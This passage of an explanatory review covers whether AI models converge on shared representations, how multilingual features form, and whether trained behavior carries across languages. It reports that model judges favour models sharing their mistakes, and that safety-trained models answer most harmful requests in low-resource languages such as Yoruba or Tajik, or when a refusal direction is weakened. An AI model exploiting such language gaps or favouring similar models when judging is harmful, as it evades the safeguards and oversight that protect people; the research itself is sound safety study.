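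| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which compares overall shape after rotating one model's vectors to fit the other's | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbor score | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The team concludes that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on a shared overall geometry. The models didn't converge even on the distances between close neighbors. The pattern was similar for videos and captions, although the neighbor score rose only with the two largest video models. The smaller video models seemed to limit similarity however good the language model was.

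A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and the team describes its result as little evidence for global convergence, not evidence against it.

### Does the correction remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that this correction can hide real convergence. The threshold tends to follow whichever layer has the highest chance-level CKA, and that need not be a layer where the two models match. If the chance level in that layer grows quickly with model size, it can cancel a real increase somewhere else in the network. They tested this on four families of language models, this time correlating CKA with size in parameters:

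| Family | Correlation of CKA with size, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

A fall to −0.85 would mean that larger LLaMA models resemble vision models less than smaller ones do, which is hard to believe. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its direction in all four families. That's a good reason to treat global convergence as an open question. But the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA figures come from three model sizes each, so they are weak evidence either way.

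Another of their results is more worrying because it affects the neighbor score too. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values in the vectors before comparing them. Without this step, the trend in the middle layers of BLOOMZ reversed for both measures, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbor score. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it shows that even the more robust finding can depend on whether extreme values are clipped.

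*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the EPFL conclusion for a different reason. The neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it linked all 1,024 inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After the same correction, this overlap also rose with model size.

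This is probably weaker evidence about global structure than it seems. Such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of those that vision and language models share. The new measure therefore mostly repeats the neighbor score with *k* = 1.

The test of distances by You and colleagues is more informative. They gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the two models. At a setting where a 10% difference cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, agreement fell to 39% of its original level for neighbors and 35% for trees. This suggests that the lengths of shared links typically differ by 10–20% between models, so the distances are clearly related. But agreement rose less with model size as the test became stricter. Larger models are more alike in which items they place together, but there is much less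 evidence that they are more alike in how close together they place them.

### Larger collections of images

Ten neighbors are about 1% of a collection of 1,024, so two models may share neighbors only because the collection contains no closer ones. Koepke and colleagues therefore kept the same 1,024 test images and enlarged the gallery, the collection that the neighbors come from.

| Gallery | Score with *k* = 10 | Score with *k* = 1 |
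|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

When *k* grew with the gallery so that it always covered the nearest 1%, the score stayed about the same. Vision and language models therefore agree on which items are broadly similar, but hardly at all on which of those are the closest matches.

Two models can agree at this fine-grained level, but the agreement doesn't extend from text to images. In Koepke and colleagues' enlarged galleries, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score of 0.008 is much lower, though still far above chance, which would give less than one in a million in the largest gallery. Shi and colleagues found the same difference as they enlarged the gallery from 256 to 16,384 images. The score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, while pairs of vision models lost much less,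 and copies of one language model trained from different random starting points lost almost nothing.

Koepke and colleagues got a similar result on a standard set of labeled photographs with 500-word captions. They measured the agreement between vision and language models as a percentage of the agreement between two vision models. It was 83–92% by CKA, which depends mostly on a few broad distinctions, but only 51–58% by a measure that ranks all the distances.

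The convergence trend has the same limit. In a gallery of a million images, better language models were no more similar to DINOv2 than weaker ones when *k* was 10, but the trend returned when *k* was 1% of the gallery. So the original finding is about broad categories. This matters for AI goals because the concept we want a model to learn and the most dangerous one it could learn instead may well fall in the same broad category. For example, an honest answer and a merely persuasive one have a lot in common. But the AI systems that people worry about all learn from huge amounts of text, so the high similarity scores between language models are probably the better guide to how much those systems share.

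### Newer models and cleaner captions

If the 2024 trend reflects a general law, later and better language models should continue it. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models. They fitted a straight line to the older models' scores and used it to predict the scores of newer models, each of which beat the original study's strongest model on at least one benchmark. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average for each one, and similarity to DINOv2 had stopped rising.

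The line fit better, though still not well, when Koepke and colleagues measured capability by text prediction or commonsense sentence completion. Recent models score close to the maximum on these benchmarks, which leaves little room to see a trend. The plateau could also come from the vision model, which stayed fixed while the language models improved. Koepke and colleagues found the same plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2 but didn't test newer vision models alongside the newer language models.

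Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the Wikipedia captions had affected the earlier results, because they are short and many give little information about what the picture shows. The team compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several sets of captioned images, then correlated the neighbor score with performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

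| Captions | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Short, machine-written | 0.26 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| Detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The same detailed captions, cut to a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

In the last row, a short caption that describes the picture works nearly as well as a long one, so length isn't the main reason. With the detailed captions, similarity to DINOv3 also correlated with skill at science questions (0.73), but not significantly with skill at grade-school mathematics. Huh and colleagues had reported that models closer to DINOv2 did better on the same mathematics test. The newer result seems more natural, since a photograph contains little that would help with arithmetic.

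This conflicts with the plateau less than it appears to. A curve that rises and then flattens still produces a positive correlation overall, and Herbst and colleagues included old, weak models such as BLOOMZ, which sit on the rising part. They also looked for ten neighbors among 1,024 images, so the trend they recovered is again about broad categories. They do show that poor captions were hiding part of the agreement.

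With good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3 on agreement, better than CLIP and SigLIP 2, two systems trained specifically to match images with captions. Pairs of models of the same kind scored about 0.5. The agreement was concentrated in the later layers, and about 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of it, though the language models' vectors have between 1,536 and 5,120 entries.

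### Strong agreement overall, weak agreement up close

Language models agree with one another much more than they agree with vision models, but on some measures they still differ in the details. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, studied 16 language models, from early systems such as GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each model's representations, then correlated the rankings of different models, first over all pairs and then only over sentences close together.

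| Sentence pairs included | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.53 |
| Each sentence with its nearest 20% | about 0.31 |
| Each sentence with its nearest 0.5% | about 0.10 |

Wu and Khosla point out that their study and the EPFL study answer different questions, even though this result looks like the reverse of EPFL's, in which the local measure did well and the global one did badly. Theirs compares the levels of local and global agreement, while EPFL's looks at how agreement changes as models get more capable. Suppose that local agreement is 0.05 between weak models and 0.10 between strong ones, while global agreement is 0.53 for both. Then both papers would be right, because only local agreement rises, but global agreement is still much higher.

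The studies also measure local agreement differently. The neighbor score records which sentences are close, whereas Wu and Khosla's measure depends on the exact order of distances among close sentences. Models can agree on which sentences are close without agreeing on that order. Noise may also explain part of the drop, because distances between near neighbors span such a narrow range that a little noise can change their order.

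Wu and Khosla also tested what the overall agreement consists of by giving one model the original sentences and another model altered versions, then checking how far the correlation fell. Changes like "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle" cut it from 0.43 to 0.18. But changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" made hardly any difference. For sentences like these, most of the measured agreement seems to come from the words they contain rather than from who did what to whom. In another test, both models read lists of made-up words, and the correlation was still 0.31.

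The models may still understand who advised whom, but these results show that a high similarity score is weak evidence that two models share that distinction. An AI's goal of taking instructions from its user, rather than giving the user instructions, would depend on this kind of distinction.

### Does shared data explain the agreement?

Any of these trends could arise because better models have read more of the same text, rather than because they are converging on reality. Data that people didn't write can help separate these explanations. *The Platonic Universe*, by Duraphe, Smith and colleagues, compared models on images and spectra of galaxies from several telescopes, including the James Webb Space Telescope. The neighbor score generally rose with model capacity on these data too. This gives the Platonic view some support, since a galaxy's spectrum doesn't depend on what people choose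 to write about. But the test is only partial, because astronomers still chose the targets and designed the instruments.

To study how agreement depends on the amount of data, Bangachev and colleagues sorted common English words by frequency. They found that text models agree more about frequent words than rare ones. The shortfall in agreement for rarer words was roughly proportional to one over the square root of their frequency, as with ordinary sampling error. Across 435 pairs of models, agreement also tended to increase with the amount of training data used for the less-trained model in each pair.

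On this account, every model's representation is a common signal plus noise, and more data reduces the noise. This could explain why representations grow more alike as models become more capable, even if what they are converging toward stays the same. The common signal could reflect the world or only the web text used for training, since a word that is frequent in one model's training text is frequent in the others' too. The account also suggests that models will agree least about unusual concepts. None of the models studied had more than 4 billion parameters, while the largest current ones have over a trillion, so noise may matter much less in those.

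### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

Comparing models' errors is a sharper test of why they agree. If they agree because they have all learned about the same world, they should give the same right answers but different wrong ones, whereas if they agree because they learned from the same sources, they should often share wrong answers too.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public collections of multiple-choice results. The first covers 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong options. The second covers 349 models on about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. There the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

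Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where they had the information, architecture and size. In the first collection, their statistical model predicts a shared-error rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

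Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so raw agreement is misleading. Goel and colleagues correct for this with

similarity = (*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *c* is the probability that the two models pick the same option and *e* is the probability expected if their mistakes were independent. For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options,

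*e* = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.65

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong in the same way. If the models actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.28. Independent models would score zero. This score rose as models became more capable.

Such results fit the shared-data view better than a simple version of the Platonic one, in which models lose their individual mistakes as they approach the truth. But the shared errors could also have other causes. Strong models get the easy questions right, so their errors are mostly on hard ones, where one wrong option may seem right to any sensible reasoner. Some answer keys are also probably wrong, so two models that share an "error" may both be correct. Neither study measured how much training data the models had in common, so it's unclear how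 much of the rise is due to shared data.

Shared errors matter whatever their cause, because developers increasingly use models to check other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-form answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as correct, and 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%.

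## Do larger models hold more features shared across languages and inputs?

Models could grow more alike without becoming more abstract, so the claim that larger models use more abstract features needs separate evidence. Most of that evidence is about features shared across languages. Language models clearly have features that respond to the same meaning in several languages, and they tend to develop more of these features as they train on more text. It's less clear that adding parameters has the same effect. A comparison of two Claude models suggests that it does, but broader comparisons give mixed results.

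### The circuit for the opposite of "small"

The smallness features in Claude 3.5 Haiku belong to a circuit, a set of features and the connections through which they affect one another. Lindsey and colleagues traced this circuit on prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness combine with features for oppositeness to activate features for largeness. Other features in the first few layers detect the prompt's language, for example from an opening quotation mark in a French sentence. The largeness and language features together determine the output word.

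The team tested this account by replacing one part of the circuit at a time:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Model's new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Features for synonyms in place of opposites | A synonym of "small", in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Features for hotness in place of smallness | The opposite of "hot", in the prompt's language |
| Language | Features that detect a different language | The opposite of "small", in the new language |

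Like the hotness features, the synonym features came from an English prompt and worked in all three languages, though they had to be set to about four times their usual strength to change the answer. The features can therefore control the answer, but this result is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces it.

The three circuits also differ more than this outline shows. Only ten of the 27 multilingual features influenced the answer enough to appear in all three traced circuits. The oppositeness features seem to act partly by changing which earlier words the model attends to, and the tracing method can't capture that step.

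### Counting shared features

To find out how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues ran paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations, through Haiku and a smaller model. For each pair of texts they computed

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in either text

Suppose an English paragraph activates 400 features, its French translation activates 380, and 200 features are active in both. Then 580 features are active in at least one of the texts, and the overlap is 200/580, or 0.34. An unrelated French paragraph that also activates 380 features might share only 60 with the English one, for an overlap of 60/720, or 0.08. The gap between the two scores reflects shared meaning.

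The overlap between translations was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese pairs, which don't share an alphabet. Anthropic summarizes this comparison by saying that Haiku has more than twice the smaller model's proportion of shared features.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that shared features become more common with scale, but they compared only two models, which isn't enough to establish a trend. Haiku may differ from the smaller model in its training data as well as its size, and each model needs its own dictionary of features, which can affect the count of shared ones.

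Anthropic later found that the overlap score also rises with the length of the passage. The last sentences of paragraphs overlapped with their translations more than the first sentences did, even though the two are similar in length. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Features could have more chances to activate by accident in longer passages, but that would not explain these differences between sentences of similar length. Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads.

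### Do models think in English?

A model might answer a French prompt by translating it into English internally, working out the answer and translating it back. Its shared features would then be English features.

The main tool for studying this is the logit lens, which converts the vector *h*(*ℓ*) from an earlier layer into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer:

probabilities = softmax(*U* *h*(*ℓ*))

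where *U* contains the vectors that score each possible next token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. One task was to translate a word such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, the lens produced no sensible word. The English word "flower" then dominated for about 30 layers, and the Chinese word did so only in the last ten. The pattern was much the same in the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

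Wendler and colleagues think that Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, rather than a translation into English. They found that the vectors in these layers mostly point in directions that have little to do with choosing an output word, so the lens can't decode them. They think the concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much more English.

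Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the stronger claim that models reason in an English-centered way. They had four models write sentences in other languages, then used the lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. It often did for nouns and verbs. In two of the models, it rarely did for grammatical words such as "the". The results for Mandarin were:

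| Model | Languages in its training data | Share of Mandarin words preceded by an English equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23, 35B | 23 | 41% |

Models trained on more languages relied less on English. Schut and colleagues suggest that size might matter too, because Mixtral used English more than Llama did even for French and German, which both models had seen plenty of in training. But Aya has half as many parameters as Llama and used English least. Mixtral also isn't clearly smaller than Llama, because it has about twice as many parameters in total but uses fewer than Llama on each token.

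Their second piece of evidence comes from steering. They used sentences in different languages to build vectors meant to make a model write about a topic, such as animals. Vectors built from English sentences generally worked best, even when the model was writing in another language. If the concept space were neutral between languages, the language of the sentences shouldn't matter. However, the languages could still share the concept. A model trained mostly on English might represent English sentences with less noise, which would make the English vectors better estimates of that shared concept.

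*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models process different kinds of input in a shared space in their middle layers, and that the dominant language of the training data helps organize this space. When Baichuan 2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, read English text, its middle-layer vectors were closer to Chinese words than to English ones. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced across languages, showed no clear dominant language in its middle layers, where the logit lens mostly returned meaningless symbols. Yet an English sentence and its Chinese translation still had more similar vectors there than unrelated sentences did.

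The logit lens can only describe a vector using vocabulary words, so a concept that several languages share will look like a word from whichever language is closest. Lindsey and colleagues similarly conclude that Haiku's middle-layer features are multilingual but connect more directly to English output words, which makes English the default output. Most plausibly, models have shared concepts with a slant toward the dominant language. The slant could still matter for goals. A model trained to be fair might follow the meaning of the English word "fair", even where the corresponding words in other languages differ in meaning.

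### Sharing without English or translations

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested the role of English directly by training small models on different mixes of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 20% to 90%, and one further model saw no English at all. They found features with transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that learn to reproduce what a model's MLPs compute. They then scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

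multilingual score = −Σ *p*(*l*) log *p*(*l*) / log 5

Here *p*(*l*) is the share of the feature's activity that falls on language *l*. The score is 0 for a feature that responds to only one language, 0.43 for one that responds equally to two, and 1 for one that responds equally to all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the mix. The model without English showed the same rise and fall, so shared features don't depend on English. Some processing remained language-specific, especially for words like "the". The models also did worse on Arabic, partly because they received many Arabic words in small fragments and used their first few layers to reassemble them.

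Harrasse and colleagues did not find the rise and fall in 4-layer models, and they take this as a sign that it requires a minimum model size. But the 4-layer models were trained on simple stories and the 12-layer models on web text, so the training data may also have contributed to the difference.

Models don't seem to need translated text to share representations across languages either. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on English and Finnish, with translated sentence pairs making up between 0% and 5% of the training data. By the end of training, all four models shared representations between English and Finnish to a similar degree, and close to 60% of neurons in the middle layers barely distinguished between them. The translations may have sped up sharing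 early in training, and they slightly reduced the number of language-specific neurons.

Leino and Tiedemann also found that even in a model with random parameters, translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, perhaps because translations contain the same names. This is a reason to be wary of simple similarity scores. A different measure, which allows for linear differences between the languages, gave much higher scores for the trained models than for the untrained one.

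### How sharing develops during training

A model's size stays fixed during training, so any change in the model must come from the training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed a version of BLOOM with about a billion parameters through training. They trained a single dictionary on copies of the model saved after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, which let them see when each feature began to matter.

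Early on, many features were specific to one language, such as one that detected the main verb of an English sentence. Those that covered several languages often responded to punctuation. Later, the model relied more on features with a broader meaning, including one that represented the concept of a boss and responded to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe".

Bayazit and colleagues identified the ten features that mattered most in each language for matching a verb to its subject, as in "the dogs bark". The overlap in these features among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly between 6 and 55 billion training tokens, then rose well above its starting level. Accuracy on the task hardly changed during that rise, so a model can continue to merge its features after it has stopped getting better at the task.

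Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the other languages, and most of the features Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets. In Hindi, a verb sometimes agrees with its object as well as its subject, so grammar may explain some of the lower overlap. The study covered only one middle layer, so the languages may share more features in other layers.

### Models that know only one language

The strongest evidence that shared concepts don't require shared training comes from models that each learned a single language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such models, each with 125 million parameters, on translations of the same sentences. The average similarity between their representations, measured by CKA, was 0.78, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled so they no longer matched. English made up at most 0.1% of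 the non-English models' training text, too little to explain the result.

The team then fitted a rotation to turn one model's vectors into another's, using some of the translated sentences, and tested it on the rest. After the rotation, a sentence's closest match in the other model was its own translation 89% of the time. More flexible mappings did slightly worse on this test.

The researchers also tested whether one model could use another's concepts. Suppose the German model reads "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" ("The capital of France is"). They rotate the English model's vectors for "Italy" and substitute them for the German model's vectors for "Frankreich". If the meaning carries over, "Rom" should become more likely.

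The answer from the other country became more likely in 85% of such tests, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors. Across the five languages tested, the rate ranged from 66% to 85%. The score counts any increase in probability, so it doesn't mean the German model answered "Rom" 85% of the time. Still, the rotation came from whole sentences, and nobody had adjusted it for this task.

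*The Same but Different* also found evidence of the same circuit in a case study of English and Chinese, which included models trained on only one of the languages.

These results count against the narrowest version of the shared-data view, in which models agree because they have read the same documents. They fit the broader version, since people write about similar things in every language. Models of languages with similar grammar agreed most. For example, CKA was 0.82 for English and German but 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic.

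Agreement also rose as training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language. Models trained on more text were generally larger, but agreement rose even when the amount of text increased and model size stayed the same, so more data can increase agreement without extra parameters.

### What happens when only size changes

Few studies isolate the effect of size. The best way to do so is to compare models from one family, because they usually have similar designs and training data.

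Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, had five models solve the same school mathematics problems in six languages. Their dictionaries allowed exactly 128 features to be active at a time. They counted how many of the 128 were active in both of two languages:

| Model | Parameters | Features shared between two languages |
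|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 87–96% |
| Qwen3 (two sizes) | 1.7 and 4 billion | 11–15% in the shallowest layers tested, 50–62% in the deepest |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8 billion | 1–17% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 4–6% |

The two Qwen models gave very similar results, although one has more than twice as many parameters. Models of about the same size from different families differed greatly. Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale, at least among models this small. But the percentages include features that any two mathematics problems would share, so Gemma's figure may partly reflect features that respond to almost everything. A second test also gave reason for caution, because training the dictionary to make the languages look more alike didn't consistently reduce how much swapping feature values between languages disturbed the models.

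*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison of model sizes. It examines how models choose verb endings, as in the Spanish "yo hablo" ("I speak") and "tú hablas" ("you speak"). An attention module has several heads, each of which moves information between words in its own way. The researchers ran a model on a prompt with "tú", but replaced one head's output with its output from the same prompt with "yo". If "hablo" became more likely, that head helped match the verb to its subject. Repeating this for every head showed which heads mattered for this in each language.

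Among languages that change the verb to match its subject, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59. These maps had much less in common with those for languages like Chinese and Swedish, which don't change the verb. English fell in between, and was closer to Spanish and similar languages for "he speaks", where the verb takes an ending, than for "I speak", where it doesn't. The models therefore seem to share a circuit when two languages require the same operation.

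Gidi and colleagues then compared 12 models with between about 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, including five sizes of BLOOM and three of Qwen2. Sharing increased with size in some model families, but leveled off or changed only a little in others. Models more accurate at the task didn't reliably share more either. In one BLOOM model, however, sharing generally increased during training.

This study may be weak evidence about concepts such as smallness, because it covers only attention heads and one point of grammar. A small model might already have an efficient shared circuit for verb endings but lack the capacity for a shared concept of honesty. Still, together with the results on training, the study suggests that claims about "scale" often combine the effects of more training and more parameters. The evidence that more training increases sharing is fairly consistent, but the evidence on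 parameters is mixed and mostly comes from models far smaller than today's best.

### Numbers, pictures and sounds

Models also share representations between different kinds of input. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3 represents "5+3" much like "five plus three". It also represents "5+3" as closer to "two plus six" than to sums with a different answer, so the similarity goes beyond matching numerals to their names. When Llama 3 read computer code, the logit lens often showed ordinary English descriptions of what the code would do next.

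The same pattern appeared in LLaVA, which takes in images, and SALMONN, which takes in audio. The middle-layer vectors for a picture or a sound were often close to those for English words describing what it contained. Changing vectors in the shared space also changed the models' outputs in predictable ways, which suggests that the models use this space.

Developers usually build such systems by attaching an image or audio component to an existing language model, then training the combination to produce text. That training rewards the new component for producing vectors that the language model can already use. Some overlap between pictures and words therefore results from the design, and doesn't show that a model would connect the two without being trained to. Zeng and colleagues also found that the overlap is incomplete, with text and pictures occupying separate regions of a model's activity.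 None of this work establishes whether larger models share more between text and images.

### True and false statements

The clearest evidence that size itself matters comes from how models represent truth. A model might use one direction to separate true from false statements about cities and another for statements about translations, or it might use the same direction for both. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on one set of simple statements and tested them on others. They compared three sizes of Llama 2 and found that the larger models separated true from false in a more general way. The three models come from one family, so this is better evidence about size than a comparison between different companies' models, though three models are still very few.

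*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains why a truth probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" can fail on negated ones like "Paris is not in Italy". The models studied had one direction that tracked truth in general and another that tracked it but reversed when a statement was negated. A probe trained only on positive statements picks up a mixture of the two. Training on both positive and negated statements separates them, which shows that the models did have the more general concept and that the failure came from the probe's training examples.

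Orgad and colleagues (2024) reported less encouraging results in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. The probes they trained to detect a model's wrong answers often failed on new kinds of task. They concluded that models represent truthfulness in several ways, depending on the skills a task requires. Both teams worked mainly with models of fewer than 15 billion parameters, so larger models may represent truth in a more unified way. If they don't, training a model to be honest about simple facts might not make it honest about harder questions, which are the most difficult for people to check.

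## Does behavior trained in one language carry over to others?

If training attaches a behavior to a language-independent feature, the behavior should also appear in languages that weren't in the training examples. Researchers can test this by training a model only in English and measuring how its behavior changes in other languages. If larger models rely more on features shared across languages, their trained behavior should carry over better.

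Behavior trained in one language, including harmful behavior, often carries over to others. It carries over best to languages that the model represents much as it represents English, and worst to languages with little training data. There is little evidence that model size alone helps. In the closest thing to a direct test, the larger model did worse on the less common languages.

### Learning to be less toxic in English

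Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which here makes the non-toxic continuation more likely and the toxic one less likely. They then had each model write 25 continuations of each toxic prompt in a set covering 17 languages, and measured how often at least one was toxic.

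| Model | Parameters trained | Toxic before | Toxic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | All | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | All | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | Under 2% | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | Under 2% | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | Under 2% | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8B | Under 2% | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The smallest models improved most, but the table can't show whether size matters, because the larger models also got a much lighter form of training. Li and colleagues think the lighter training very likely explains the difference.

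They also looked for the cause of the transfer inside mGPT, using a probe for toxic English comments to find 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic text. Some of these neurons made words on one theme, such as sex or corruption, more likely in several languages. Turning down all 36 reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had reduced the activity of the same neurons in every language. This is some of the most direct evidence that training can act on features that languages share, although it comes from one small model. Toxicity may also be an easy case, because it depends heavily on word choice.

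The training carried over better to languages that mGPT represented more similarly to English. For 200 toxic prompts, Li and colleagues measured how often the closest English sentence in mGPT's representations was the correct translation. This accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity at 0.73. Spanish, Dutch and other relatives of English did well on both measures, while toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. But those four languages also had the least text in mGPT's training data, so the correlation doesn't show that similarity itself causes transfer.

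Experiments that train models to represent different languages more similarly have had modest results. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) did this while training a model to pick out details from users' requests. In languages without training examples, accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.7 out of 100, still far below the 77.0 in languages with training examples. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) examines why this approach can fail in a model with 270 million parameters. One hypothesis is that training for similarity and training for the task push the parameters in opposite directions.

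Transfer also depends on the task. InstructGPT followed instructions in French after training in English, but Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference training on mostly English data made models worse at answering questions in other languages. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) found better transfer with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score another model's answers. A reward model trained in one language could guide the training of a summarizer or chatbot in a second language, sometimes better than a reward model trained in the second language. In this case, the ability to score answers carries over, but the summarizer or chatbot is still trained in the new language.

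### A shared way of refusing

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research on English found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activity. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, estimated this direction in several languages and found that the directions were roughly parallel. Strengthening the English direction stopped Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, from answering any harmful requests in most of the 14 languages tested. The German and Thai directions worked about as well, and weakening any of the three made the model answer more harmful requests.

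A model could therefore determine whether to refuse before it determines which language to answer in. This fits a finding from Harrasse and colleagues, who switched a model's output language by changing a small set of features in its last layers.

Yet the unmodified models were much less safe in some languages than in others. Three models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters answered 0.4–9.6% of harmful requests in English but 57–83% in Yoruba, a West African language with little training data. Wang and colleagues explain that a model has to recognize a request as harmful before it can refuse. In English, harmful and harmless requests form separate clusters in the model's representations, but in many other languages the clusters overlap. The harmful requests that the models answered lie between the two clusters.

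To measure the overlap, they used the silhouette score. For each request,

score = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance to requests of its own kind and *b* is its average distance to requests of the other kind. An average near 1 means that the clusters are well separated, and one near 0 means that they overlap. In Llama 3.1, the average was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. But it was 0.32 for Yoruba, even though the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Separation by this measure can't be the whole explanation.

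The pattern is clearer in Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, which adds three languages and tests a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

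Strengthening the English refusal direction lowered the Belarusian rate to 1%, but lowered the Bashkir and Tajik rates only to 41% and 43%. Since the model can evidently refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, much of the problem seems to be that it rarely recognizes harmful requests in those languages.

The refusal direction is also less universal than the 2025 results suggested. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions were not. Ivanova concludes that directions from the least safe languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That may be slightly too strong, since the Tajik direction had a sizable effect on Belarusian.

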